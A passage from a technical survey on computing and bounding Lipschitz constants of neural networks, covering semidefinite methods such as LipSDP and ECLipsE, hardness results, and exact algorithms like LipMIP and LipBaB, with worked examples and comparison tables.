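How much of this factor is a real loss depends on the network. For a linear score difference with weights v, the exact ℓ∞ radius is the gap divided by ‖v‖₁, while converting from the Euclidean radius gives the gap divided by √d ‖v‖₂. The two are equal if all the weights have the same magnitude. If the score difference depends on a single pixel, the converted radius is 28 times too small on MNIST, even if the Euclidean constant is exact.

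Fazlyab and colleagues also bound the constant for ℓq inputs and ℓp outputs by n^(1/p − 1/q) L, where L is the Euclidean constant. Their derivation works only when p is at most 2 and q is at least 2, a condition they don't state, and it uses the same n for the number of inputs and outputs. The sum of d inputs, for example, has a Euclidean constant of √d and an ℓ∞ constant of d, but with p and q both infinite, the formula bounds the ℓ∞ constant by √d. This error does not affect certified radii if the inputs are measured in the ℓ∞ norm and the scores in the Euclidean norm.

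## Semidefinite bounds for larger networks

Fazlyab and colleagues had to cut their deepest networks into pieces because LipSDP uses a single large matrix. For n hidden layers of w neurons, this matrix has about nw rows, and LipSDP-Neuron has about nw multipliers to choose. Solving a semidefinite program with A rows and B variables takes time proportional to A³ + A²B². For LipSDP-Neuron, Xu and Sivaranjani worked this out in *ECLipsE* (2024) as n⁴w⁴, so doubling the width or the depth would multiply the time by 16.

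Xu and Sivaranjani measured somewhat slower growth. On a laptop with 12 cores and 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron took 89 seconds for 10 layers of 100 neurons and 789 seconds for 20 layers. With 80 neurons per layer, 20 layers took 303 seconds, and 30 layers exceeded the 15-minute limit. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) later wrote in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that the computation required grows exponentially with depth, but they had earlier calculated that it grows as the fourth power of depth.

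Semidefinite solvers can run out of memory before running time becomes the limit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, attribute this to the interior-point methods that standard solvers use, which need enormous amounts of memory. For a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, LipSDP's matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Storing them all in double precision takes 20 GB before the solver starts.

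### Chordal-LipSDP

Most of those entries are zero, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xue and colleagues use this pattern to replace the large constraint with many small ones. With three groups of variables, the matrix (with its sign reversed, so that it must have no negative eigenvalue) has the form

[ P_1, R_1, 0 ; R_1ᵀ, P_2, R_2 ; 0, R_2ᵀ, P_3 ].

This matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when one can split the middle block into P_2 = P′ + P″ so that neither of the smaller matrices

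[ P_1, R_1 ; R_1ᵀ, P′ ] and [ P″, R_2 ; R_2ᵀ, P_3 ]

has one. One direction is clear, since adding the two smaller matrices in their proper places gives back the large one. The other direction is a theorem about matrices with *chordal* sparsity, a property of the graph that joins two variables whenever their entry in the matrix can be nonzero. The solver chooses the splits along with the multipliers.

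Chordal-LipSDP gives exactly the same bound as LipSDP. For the largest network that Xue and colleagues tested, with two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons, it replaces one 2,452-row constraint with 49 constraints of at most 100 rows each. Their networks had random weights, and they ran the MOSEK solver on a 28-core machine with 125 GB of memory. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers, but not always faster at 10 layers or fewer, where setting up the extra constraints can take more time than it saves.

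Xue and colleagues also report bounds at least ten times lower when they couple nearby neurons, but those bounds rely on the false lemma behind LipSDP-Network.

### ECLipsE

ECLipsE goes through the network one layer at a time and carries forward a matrix that limits how far the neurons can have moved. Let δ_0 be the change in the input and δ_k the change in the outputs of hidden layer k. For any diagonal matrix Λ_k of nonnegative multipliers, the inequality for ReLU gives

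δ_kᵀ Λ_k (W_k δ_{k−1} − δ_k) ≥ 0.

Suppose that a matrix M_{k−1} with only positive eigenvalues satisfies δ_{k−1}ᵀ M_{k−1} δ_{k−1} ≤ ‖δ_0‖². This is true at the start, with M_0 = I. Subtracting the nonnegative quantity above from the left-hand side keeps the inequality true. Minimising the result over δ_{k−1} then leaves a quadratic form in δ_k alone, with the matrix

M_k = Λ_k − ¼ Λ_k W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k.

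So δ_kᵀ M_k δ_k ≤ ‖δ_0‖² as well. If M_k has only positive eigenvalues, the process can continue. After the last hidden layer of a network with m weight matrices, it gives

L² = largest eigenvalue of W_m M_{m−1}⁻¹ W_mᵀ.

An input change of length at most 1 keeps δ_k inside an ellipsoid, but the product bound allows δ_k to be anywhere in a ball.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that LipSDP's large constraint holds if and only if all the small ones do, so the recursion itself loses no accuracy, and optimising all the Λ_k together would return LipSDP's value. ECLipsE loses some accuracy because it fixes each Λ_k before it reaches the later layers. It chooses Λ_k to minimise the largest eigenvalue of W_{k+1} M_k⁻¹ W_{k+1}ᵀ by solving a small semidefinite program that involves only two neighbouring weight matrices. The total time is proportional to nw⁴.

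ECLipsE-Fast doesn't look ahead even one layer. It gives every neuron in layer k the same multiplier,

λ_k = 2 / σ_k, where σ_k is the largest eigenvalue of W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ.

This formula replaces the semidefinite program and reduces the time to nw³. With this choice, M_k − I/σ_k has no negative eigenvalue, so ECLipsE-Fast never returns more than the product bound. In their proof, Xu and Sivaranjani write M_k as equal to I/σ_k, but if the two were equal at every layer, the method would return exactly the product bound.

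### The recursion on two hidden layers

Take the hidden layer of networks A and B and add a second one with two neurons. The weights are

W_1 = (1, −1)ᵀ, W_2 = [ 1, 1 ; 1, −1 ], W_3 = (1, 1).

Without biases, this network computes |x| + ReLU(x). Its slope is 2 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so the true constant is 2. Each weight matrix has spectral norm √2, and the product bound is 2.83.

ECLipsE-Fast proceeds as follows:

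1. W_1W_1ᵀ = [ 1, −1 ; −1, 1 ] has largest eigenvalue 2, so λ_1 = 1 and M_1 = [ 0.75, 0.25 ; 0.25, 0.75 ].
2. W_2M_1⁻¹W_2ᵀ = [ 2, 0 ; 0, 4 ], so λ_2 = 2/4 = 0.5 and M_2 = [ 0.375, 0 ; 0, 0.25 ].
3. L² = 1/0.375 + 1/0.25 = 6.67, so the bound is 2.58.

ECLipsE chooses the same multipliers in the first layer, because no other choice makes the largest eigenvalue in step 2 smaller than 4. In the second layer it gives the neurons different multipliers, 1 and 0.5. Then L² = 2 + 4 = 6, and the bound is 2.45.

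LipSDP lowers the bound further, to 2.18, because it optimizes all four multipliers together. Their values are 1.60 and 0.58 in the first layer and 1.45 and 0.52 in the second. The first pair is worse by ECLipsE's criterion because it raises the largest eigenvalue in step 2, but it gives a lower bound after the last layer.

### How much accuracy ECLipsE gives up

The loss is much smaller on random networks than in this example. Xu and Sivaranjani drew the weights at random, with four inputs and one output, and rescaled each layer to a norm between 0.4 and 1.8. For 20 layers of 80 neurons, ECLipsE's bound was 0.05% above LipSDP-Neuron's and took 28 seconds to compute instead of 303. For 50 layers of 20 neurons, the gap was 0.7%. Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time therefore loosens the bound very little on networks of this kind, although LipSDP finished within the time limit only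 on the smaller ones.

ECLipsE-Fast takes a fraction of a second on all these networks, but it is only about as tight as LipSDP-Layer. Its bound was 15% above LipSDP-Neuron's for the 20 layers of 80 neurons and 64% above for the 50 layers of 20 neurons. On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, all the semidefinite methods gave similar bounds, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend ECLipsE-Fast for these networks.

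ECLipsE scales well with depth but not with width. At 50 layers, going from 150 to 200 neurons per layer raised its running time from 388 to 1,387 seconds, and 300 neurons took more than half an hour. Xu and Sivaranjani write that their running times grow linearly with width, which conflicts with these tests and with their own w⁴ estimate. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the product bound.

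Xu and Sivaranjani's values for Combettes and Pesquet's bound appear to be too small by a factor of 2. Every value is almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's, for example 0.469 against 0.938, and 1.885 against 3.770. A constant ratio across networks of such different sizes suggests that the code omitted a factor of 2. These values make the bound look far tighter than LipSDP, and Xu and Sivaranjani call it the most accurate method on small networks, but Fazlyab and colleagues had found LipSDP to be tighter.

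### Closed-form bounds

Any diagonal Λ_k that leaves M_k with only positive eigenvalues gives a sound bound, so ECLipsE-Fast's formula is just one of many. Syed and Hu work out several others that avoid semidefinite programs:

- ECLipsE-SN multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's λ_k by a number c between 0 and 2.
- ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, 2c divided by the sum of the absolute values in its row of W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ. This requires only sums and no largest eigenvalue.
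- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns before taking those sums.
- ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal of the matrix separately and uses the largest eigenvalue only for the rest.

In the two-layer example, ECLipsE-GC with c = 1 gives 2.45, the same as ECLipsE, because the matrix in step 2 is diagonal and the row sums are exactly the values required for the two neurons.

The best c depends on the network. On network A, ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.41, and raising c from 1 to 1.3 lowers the bound to 1.24. On network B, the same change raises the bound from 2 to 2.10. Syed and Hu therefore suggest trying several values of c with each formula and keeping the smallest result, which is sound because every result is a sound bound.

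Of these formulas, ECLipsE-Shift gave the lowest bounds on Xu and Sivaranjani's MNIST networks, 3% to 8% below ECLipsE-Fast's. ECLipsE-GC gave the lowest bounds on random networks with 100 neurons per layer. At 100 layers, its bound was 67.6, compared with 74.6 for ECLipsE-Fast. Syed and Hu generated these networks with Xu and Sivaranjani's code, and their ECLipsE-Fast values agree with the earlier ones, so the networks appear to be the same. If they are, ECLipsE-GC closes about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE, which gave 57.7 in 189 seconds at that size, without solving a semidefinite program.

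### First-order solvers

Wang and colleagues keep LipSDP's single large matrix but avoid the interior-point solver. They drop the constraint that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue, and add a penalty to the objective:

minimise ζ + p · max(0, largest eigenvalue of C).

C is a slightly enlarged version of LipSDP's matrix, and at the optimum, ζ is twice the Lipschitz bound. Ordinary deep-learning software can minimise this expression by gradient descent.

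If the penalty weight p is too small, the minimum breaks the constraint and the result may not be a bound. Wang and colleagues work out how large p must be by adding constraints that already hold and so do not change the answer. For example, if the input moves by at most 1, neuron i of the first layer can change by at most the norm of its incoming weights. For one hidden layer, p = 2 + Σ_i ‖u_i‖² is enough, where u_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i. With this p, the minimum is exactly LipSDP's value, and every other point gives a larger but still sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. Wang and colleagues also give a starting point that corresponds to the product bound.

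The Lanczos algorithm computes the largest eigenvalue using only matrix-vector products, which are fast because the matrix is sparse. Its estimates approach the eigenvalue from below, so a strict certificate needs a more careful final calculation. Any error in the eigenvalue is multiplied by p, which in a deep network includes products of squared layer norms.

The code from Wang and colleagues includes an example on an MNIST classifier with 203,530 parameters, which matches one hidden layer of 256 neurons. LipSDP gives a bound of 4.82 in 47 seconds, and the first-order solver gives 4.98 in 10 seconds. Both have the same theoretical optimum, but stopping early makes the first-order solver's bound 3% looser. Wang and colleagues also report running their method on networks for CIFAR10 and for ImageNet, whose images are much larger, and say the chordal methods cannot handle these networks.

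Xu and Sivaranjani got much worse results when they ran the solver, called LipDiff, on two 80 GB A100 graphics processors. Its bound was 1.7 times the product bound for 20 layers of 80 neurons, and more than two million times the product bound for 50 layers of 40 neurons. These results are hard to explain, because LipDiff starts from the product bound and should only improve on it. Perhaps their runs used another starting point. The size of p in deep networks could also explain why poor solutions gave such loose bounds.

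### Adding local information

All the methods so far ignore the biases, so none can return less than 2 for network B. ECLipsE-Gen-Local bounds the constant on a ball around one input instead, and it allows every neuron its own range of slopes. Xu and Sivaranjani find these ranges during the same pass through the layers:

1. The diagonal entries of W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ are the squares of Lipschitz bounds for the inputs to the neurons of layer k.
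2. Multiplying each Lipschitz bound by the radius of the ball shows how far that neuron's input can move from its value at the centre.
3. The smallest and largest slopes of the activation over this range replace the general limits of 0 and 1.
4. The method chooses Λ_k with the new limits and moves on to the next layer. (If some of the smallest slopes are not zero, M_{k−1} gains an extra term.)

In the ball of radius 2 around x = 3, the first neuron of network B has inputs between 1 and 5, so its slope is always 1, and the second has inputs between −5 and −1, so its slope is always 0. The most accurate variant can then bring the bound arbitrarily close to 1, which certifies the true distance of 2. The closed-form variant has to lower the first neuron's smallest slope from 1 to 0. It gives a bound of 1.22 and a certified radius of 1.63, still larger than LipSDP's radius of 1.

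Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never increase LipSDP's optimal bound. They also find that on very small balls their bounds approach the norm of the derivative at the centre, the smallest value a sound bound could have there. Computation time still grows linearly with depth, but each input needs its own calculation.

The paper's formula for the tanh activation contains an error. For a neuron whose input lies between a and b, it gives the largest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)). For a range from −1 to 1 this is 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1. The general rule in step 3 is correct, so an implementation only has to use 1 as the largest slope whenever the range contains zero.

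### Other layers and norms

One can write a convolution out as a matrix and apply any of these methods, but M_k would then need a row for each output. The convolutional layer from the discussion of the product bound, with 64 channels on a 28-by-28 grid, has 50,176 outputs. In *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024), Sulehman and Mu point out that cutting a network between layers helps with depth but not with width, so they partition the convolutions themselves. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024), Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer instead derive a separate condition for each layer from dissipativity, a concept from control theory that limits how much a system's output can grow relative to its input.

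Residual blocks fit the semidefinite approach well. If the input to a block x + W_2 ReLU(W_1 x) changes by δ, its output changes by δ + W_2 s, where s is the change in the hidden neurons' outputs. LipSDP's condition remains quadratic when ‖W_2 s‖² is replaced with ‖δ + W_2 s‖². For the block x − ReLU(x), this gives the exact Lipschitz constant of 1, while adding the constants of the two branches gives 2.

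GroupSort activations sort their inputs within small groups, as MaxMin does within pairs. Sorting leaves the sum of a group unchanged and never moves two vectors further apart. If a is the change in a group's inputs and s the change in its outputs, then sᵀTs ≤ aᵀTa for every T = λI + γE with λ ≥ 0, where every entry of E is 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* builds a matrix T_k of this form for each layer. The large constraint then falls apart into one small condition per layer:

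W_1ᵀT_1W_1 ⪯ ρI, W_2ᵀT_2W_2 ⪯ T_1, …, W_mᵀW_m ⪯ T_{m−1},

where X ⪯ Y means that X − Y has no positive eigenvalue. If network A sorted its two hidden values instead of applying ReLU, it would output max(x, −x) + min(x, −x), which is always 0. The choice T_1 = E gives ρ = 0, the exact answer, while the product bound is 2.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, a semidefinite program can bound the Lipschitz constant directly and avoid the factor of √d lost in converting a Euclidean bound. Raghunathan and colleagues had already published such a program for networks with one hidden layer in 2018. LipSDP can be adapted to ℓ∞ for a single score difference by replacing ρ‖δ‖² with Σ_i μ_i δ_i² and minimising the sum of the μ_i. No δ_i² exceeds ‖δ‖_∞², so the square root of that sum bounds the ℓ∞ constant. Setting every μ_i to ρ recovers the converted bound, so the optimum can't be worse. For a linear score difference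 with weights v, the optimal bound is exactly ‖v‖₁.

### Sizes, bounds and times

The table compares the global Euclidean methods on networks of the same size where possible. "Laptop" means Xu and Sivaranjani's 12-core machine with 16 GB of memory.

| Method | Layers × neurons | Bound / LipSDP-Neuron | Bound / product bound | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 20 × 80 | 1 | 0.76 | 303 s | Laptop |
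| LipSDP-Layer | 20 × 80 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 125 s | Laptop |
| Chordal-LipSDP | up to 50 × 50 | 1 | same as LipSDP | plotted only | 28 cores, 125 GB |
| ECLipsE | 20 × 80 | 1.0005 | 0.77 | 28 s | Laptop |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 20 × 80 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.05 s | Laptop |
| ECLipsE-GC | 20 × 100 | 1.09 | 0.87 | plotted only | not stated |
| LipDiff, run by Xu and Sivaranjani | 20 × 80 | 2.25 | 1.72 | 22 s | Two A100s |
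| LipDiff, example in its code | 1 × 256 | 1.03 | – | 10 s | Graphics processor |

In 2025, Syed and Hu's largest networks had 100 layers of 160 neurons, or about 16,000 hidden neurons. ECLipsE-Fast had handled about 50,000 a year earlier, which is still no more than the number of outputs from the single convolutional layer above. Kuang and colleagues' 2026 comparison applied ECLipsE to only 200 hidden neurons.

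## Computing the constant exactly, or nearly so

Measuring how far a sound bound lies above the true Lipschitz constant requires knowing the constant itself, which several algorithms can compute for small ReLU networks.

A ReLU network is linear wherever its activation pattern stays the same, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over the patterns that an input can produce. For network B this maximum is 1, while SeqLip's maximum over all possible combinations of activations, including those no input can produce, is 2. An exact method therefore has to search through the patterns and use the biases to check which ones an input can produce.

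This check can go wrong at the kinks. At x = 0 both neurons of network B receive zero, and a program that counts zero as "on" would find a slope of 2. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give a similar example. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, but the library PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero. They prove that such errors cannot occur in networks in *general position*, where the kinks of different neurons do not coincide by accident, so with d inputs no d + 1 of them meet at one point. Almost every choice of weights and biases satisfies this condition. Network B does not, because it has one input and two kinks at the same point.

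### Hardness

Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. Their result left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could always get within, say, a factor of 2.

Jordan and Dimakis proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the Lipschitz constant within a factor of d^(1−c) for any c > 0, where d is the number of inputs. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Their result applies to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations and networks with two hidden layers.

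The proof turns a graph into a network whose ℓ∞ constant is the size of the graph's largest independent set, meaning the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Approximating that size is a famously hard problem. The construction has three steps:

1. Give each vertex i an input x_i, and use ReLU neurons to clip it to the range from −1 to 1.
2. Add a neuron for each vertex that turns on only if its own input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two neighbouring vertices can then never have their neurons on together.
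3. Divide each neuron's output by one plus the number of its neighbours, and add up the results.

Each neuron that is on then contributes exactly 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The contributions never cancel, because an input near 1 can only raise the output and an input near −1 can only lower it. For three vertices in a row, the largest independent set is the two ends. With inputs just inside (1, −1, 1), the neurons for both ends are on and the gradient is (½, −1, ½), whose ℓ1 norm is 2.

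*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves the stronger result that approximating the Lipschitz constant within *any* factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. The reason is that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network f with one hidden layer and no biases is positive anywhere. If f is never positive, the two-hidden-layer network ReLU(f(x)) is always zero and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the constant is positive. Any approximation with a guaranteed factor would have to distinguish these two cases.

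These theorems concern the worst case. An algorithm could still be fast on most trained networks, and a quickly computed bound could still be tight on some of them.

### Convex networks with few inputs

An exact algorithm can be practical when there are few inputs. With n neurons in one hidden layer and d inputs, the kinks divide the input space into at most about n^d regions, and an algorithm can visit them all. But with 1,000 neurons, going from 3 inputs to 6 raises that bound from about 10⁹ to 10¹⁸. *Parameterized Hardness* shows that, under standard assumptions, no exact algorithm for general networks can run in time g(d) times a fixed polynomial in the size of the network, where g depends only on d.

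Two papers from 2026 extend this to input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Such a network with one hidden layer can be written as a sum of terms ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i). Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ‖Σ w_i‖_q over all subsets of the neurons.

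Here some input always reaches the maximum over subsets, whatever the biases. Let v be the sum of the best subset, and let u be a direction of length 1 with ⟨v, u⟩ = ‖v‖_q. Far enough along u, every neuron with ⟨w_i, u⟩ > 0 is on and every neuron with ⟨w_i, u⟩ < 0 is off. The weights of the neurons that are on add up to a vector whose inner product with u is at least ‖v‖_q, so the maximum is reached there. Network A is input-convex, which is why its constant is 1 for all biases. The argument does not apply to Network B because it has a negative output weight.

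For input-convex networks the difficulty depends on the norm:

- For ℓ1 perturbations, the calculation is easy. One needs the largest single entry of the sum, so for each input one adds up only the positive weights, or only the negative ones.
- For ℓ∞ perturbations, one needs the largest ℓ1 norm. It is enough to try each of the 2^d ways of assigning signs to the inputs and, for each, keep the neurons whose signed weights have a positive sum. This is fast for ten inputs and hopeless for 784.
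- For every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, including the Euclidean norm, Das and colleagues prove that no algorithm can separate the dependence on d in this way, under the same kind of assumption. Visiting all the regions is then essentially the best one can do.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove the Euclidean case independently and also study approximation. Known algorithms get within a factor of 1 + ε in time that grows like (1/ε)^O(d), and the paper shows that the exponent has to depend on d. A fixed accuracy of 10% therefore remains feasible with few inputs, but each further digit of accuracy takes much more time as d rises. Das and colleagues mention other independent proofs, one of them from an automated AI pipeline.

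### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm, LipMIP, computes the exact local constant for ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbations over a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. It solves the search over patterns as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Every neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose its input z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0. Two inequalities then link a to z:

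l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

If a = 1, z must be between 0 and u, and if a = 0, it must be between l and 0. (Jordan and Dimakis print a different pair, which would exclude some valid inputs. With l = −3 and u = 1, for example, neither value of a would allow z = −2.)

The neuron's output is the product y = a·z, which is not linear. But because a is 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe it exactly:

l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and z − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

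With a = 1, the second pair forces y = z. With a = 0, the first pair forces y = 0.

LipMIP uses the same technique for the gradient. Backpropagation works from output to input, multiplying by each layer's weight matrix and then by its on-off variables, so it needs only products of the same kind. Interval arithmetic gives the bounds on all these quantities. A few more integer variables encode the absolute values in the gradient norm, which the solver then maximises.

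While it runs, the solver keeps track of the largest gradient norm found so far and a proven upper bound on the norm over everything it has not yet ruled out. The true constant lies between the two. If the solver stops early, the upper bound is still sound, and dividing it by the largest norm found gives the maximum factor by which it could overestimate the constant.

On network B, LipMIP would return 2, because the network is not in general position and the program allows both neurons to be on at x = 0. Slightly lowering both biases separates the kinks and reduces the answer to 1.

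Linear constraints cannot express the Euclidean norm. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Sbihi and colleagues that uses a quadratic formulation instead.

For several classes, Jordan and Dimakis propose a single run that covers all pairs of classes. They measure a change in the scores by the largest change in any single score or in any difference between two scores. The resulting constant is at least as large as every cross-Lipschitz constant, so dividing the margin by it gives a valid radius. But including the single scores can make the radius much smaller. In the earlier example with scores 11x and 10x, the constant is 11 and the radius at x = 2 is 0.18, compared with 2 from the pairwise formula.

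### LipBaB

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses branch and bound, which splits the input region into smaller pieces and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. It works for any ℓp norm and for both local and global constants.

1. Mark each neuron as on, off or undecided over the region.
2. Multiply out the gradient with the interval from 0 to 1 in place of each undecided neuron. Take the largest absolute value that each entry could have, and compute the norm of the resulting matrix. This is a sound bound for the region.
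3. Choose the region with the largest bound and pick an undecided neuron in its earliest undecided layer. Split the region into the part where this neuron is on and the part where it is off.
4. Use a linear program to check whether each part contains any input, and drop it if not. Update the other neurons and compute new bounds.
5. Repeat until the region with the largest bound has no undecided neuron. Its bound is then the exact constant.

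For network B, the first bound is 2, because each of the two neurons contributes a slope between 0 and 1. Splitting on the first neuron gives the regions x > 0 and x < 0. Exactly one neuron is on in each region, so the slope is 1 in both, and the search ends after one split.

If the network has p linear regions, LipBaB creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems. The user can stop it early, once the upper bound is within a chosen factor of the largest exact value found so far. The table gives the Euclidean results of Bhowmick and colleagues, who ran their code on Google Colab. Each input coordinate ranges from 0 to 1 for the first network and from 0 to 0.1 for the others.

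| Inputs | Hidden layers | First bound | Exact constant | First bound / exact | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, 5 | 8.81 | 6.77 | 1.3 | 0.09 s |
| 10 | 15, 10 | 13.0 | 9.53 | 1.4 | 0.28 s |
| 10 | 20, 15, 10 | 101.9 | 40.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 s |
| 10 | 30, 30, 30 | 139.8 | 19.5 | 7.2 | 79 s |

The last network has 90 hidden neurons and about 10²⁷ conceivable patterns, so discarding regions saves a great deal of work. Most of the improvement comes early. After 19 seconds, the bound was guaranteed to be within a factor of 2 of the exact value, and it was actually only 1.6 times that value.

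How exact the result is depends on the accuracy of the linear-programming solver. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that the solver may in rare cases accept a pattern that no input quite reaches. The result would then be too large, but still a sound upper bound.

*ExLipBaB* (2026) extends exact branch and bound to other piecewise linear networks, including those with GroupSort activations. Its experiments include small networks trained to reproduce the absolute value function.

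### Tightening a relaxation step by step

LiPopt (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) gives upper bounds that the user can tighten by allowing more computation. It applies to networks with continuously differentiable activations. It treats each neuron's slope s_i as an unknown number between 0 and 1, so that bounding the gradient becomes a matter of bounding a polynomial. To prove that a polynomial P never exceeds λ, it writes λ − P as a sum of products of quantities that can't be negative, such as s_i and 1 − s_i. Allowing products of higher degree can lower the smallest provable λ but never raise it.

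A small example shows the effect. Take three hidden neurons with output weights of 1 and incoming weight vectors of length 1, at angles of 120° to each other. The squared gradient norm is

P = s_1² + s_2² + s_3² − s_1s_2 − s_1s_3 − s_2s_3.

With products of at most two factors, the smallest provable λ is 1.5, which bounds the Lipschitz constant by √1.5, or about 1.22. With three factors, one can use the identity

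1 − P = (1 − s_1)(1 − s_2)(1 − s_3) + s_1s_2s_3 + s_1(1 − s_1) + s_2(1 − s_2) + s_3(1 − s_3).

Every term on the right is at least zero, so the bound falls to 1, which is exact. LipSDP gives 1.06 for this network.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the degree. For 100 neurons there are about 1.4 million products of up to three factors, although some can be left out if the connections are sparse. Raising the degree also doesn't address reachability. On a smooth version of network B, the polynomial still allows both slopes to be 1 together, so with the full slope range the bound stays at 2 at every degree.

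Splitting the input region supplies the missing information. According to Kuang and colleagues, Biertümpfel and colleagues (2026) run a semidefinite program inside an exponential-time search to reduce the looseness from ignoring biases and neurons that are never on. Splitting network B at x = 0, as LipBaB does, would let a semidefinite program give a bound of 1 on each side, and so for the whole network.

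### Measuring cheaper methods against the exact constant

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure how far other methods overestimate the constant for ℓ∞ perturbations. They trained 20 networks, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and computed local constants on ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. For a second group of networks, with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons, the region was the whole box in which each input ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives each method's average value divided by the exact constant, with the average time on an 8-core desktop.

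| Method | 1s and 7s | Time | Ten inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 1 | 69 s | 1 | 39 s |
| LipLP | 1.39 | 0.23 s | 4.62 | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | 1.63 | 0.002 s | 4.88 | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP-Network (not sound) | 2.14 | 21 s | 1.39 | 2.7 s |
| Greedy SeqLip (not sound) | 2.20 | 0.02 s | 1.99 | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | 3.13 | under 0.001 s | 10.97 | under 0.001 s |

LipLP is LipMIP with the on-off variables allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, and FastLip is an interval method by Weng and colleagues. Both use the local region and do well on the small balls, where many neurons cannot switch, but badly on the whole box. The last three methods compute global Euclidean values, which Jordan and Dimakis convert to the ℓ∞ norm by multiplying by the square root of the number of inputs. Their ratios therefore include the losses from using a global constant and converting the norm,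 as well as each method's own error.

Jordan and Dimakis label LipSDP an upper bound, but they ran the coupled variant, which depends on the false lemma. That variant's figures may be lower than those of the sound version, LipSDP-Neuron.

Jordan and Dimakis repeated the test on 1s and 7s for ℓ1 perturbations, where LipMIP needed only 4.6 seconds on average. LipSDP's value was about 162 times the exact constant, largely because they again multiplied it by √784 = 28. This conversion was unnecessary, since the largest entry of a gradient never exceeds its Euclidean norm. Without the factor of 28, the ratio is 5.8.

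Exact values also let researchers distinguish changes in the constant during training from changes in the looseness of a bound. Jordan and Dimakis tracked the constant of small networks with two inputs and 80 hidden neurons over 1,000 passes through the training data. The constant rose during training, and so did the errors of the faster methods. Penalising the squared weights led to a larger constant than using no regulariser, while training on adversarial examples kept it lowest. These results come from one artificial dataset of 256 points, so they may not hold for image classifiers.

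Even an exact constant usually certifies a radius smaller than the true distance to the nearest change of class. For a single input, a mixed-integer program can find that distance directly by modeling the network's output without its gradient. Several groups published such programs before LipMIP. An exact local constant is more useful for certifying a whole region, because the same constant gives a radius for every input in it.

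## Local bounds from propagating intervals and linear functions

Fast-Lip computes a range for each neuron's input as the network's input varies within the ball, then uses these ranges to bound every possible gradient at once. It took milliseconds per input in Jordan and Dimakis's tests because it doesn't search through activation patterns.

### A range for every neuron

Within an ℓp ball of radius R around x, the input to a first-layer neuron with weights w differs from its value at x by at most R‖w‖_q, by the same argument as in Hein and Andriushchenko's bound. Interval arithmetic carries these ranges to deeper layers. If each output i of one layer stays within e_i of a value c_i, the input to a neuron in the next layer, with weights w_i and bias b, stays within Σ_i |w_i| e_i of Σ_i w_i c_i + b.

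If a neuron's input lies between l and u, the neuron stays on when l is at least zero and off when u is at most zero. When l is negative and u is positive, the neuron could be on or off, so a sound method has to allow any slope from 0 to 1.

Intervals ignore the way neurons move together. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(2 − x) both lie between 1 and 3, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 2 and 6, although it is always 4. Linear functions avoid this error. Both neurons are on, so they equal x + 2 and 2 − x, and x cancels in the sum. An unsettled neuron is not linear over its range, but it lies between two straight lines:

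a z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1.

Linear bound propagation works backwards from the quantity of interest to the input, replacing each neuron with one of its two bounding lines. The sign of the neuron's coefficient determines which line keeps the bound valid. This produces a linear upper bound ⟨A, x⟩ + β on the quantity, and a separate linear lower bound. The maximum of the upper bound over the ball is its value at the centre plus R‖A‖_q.

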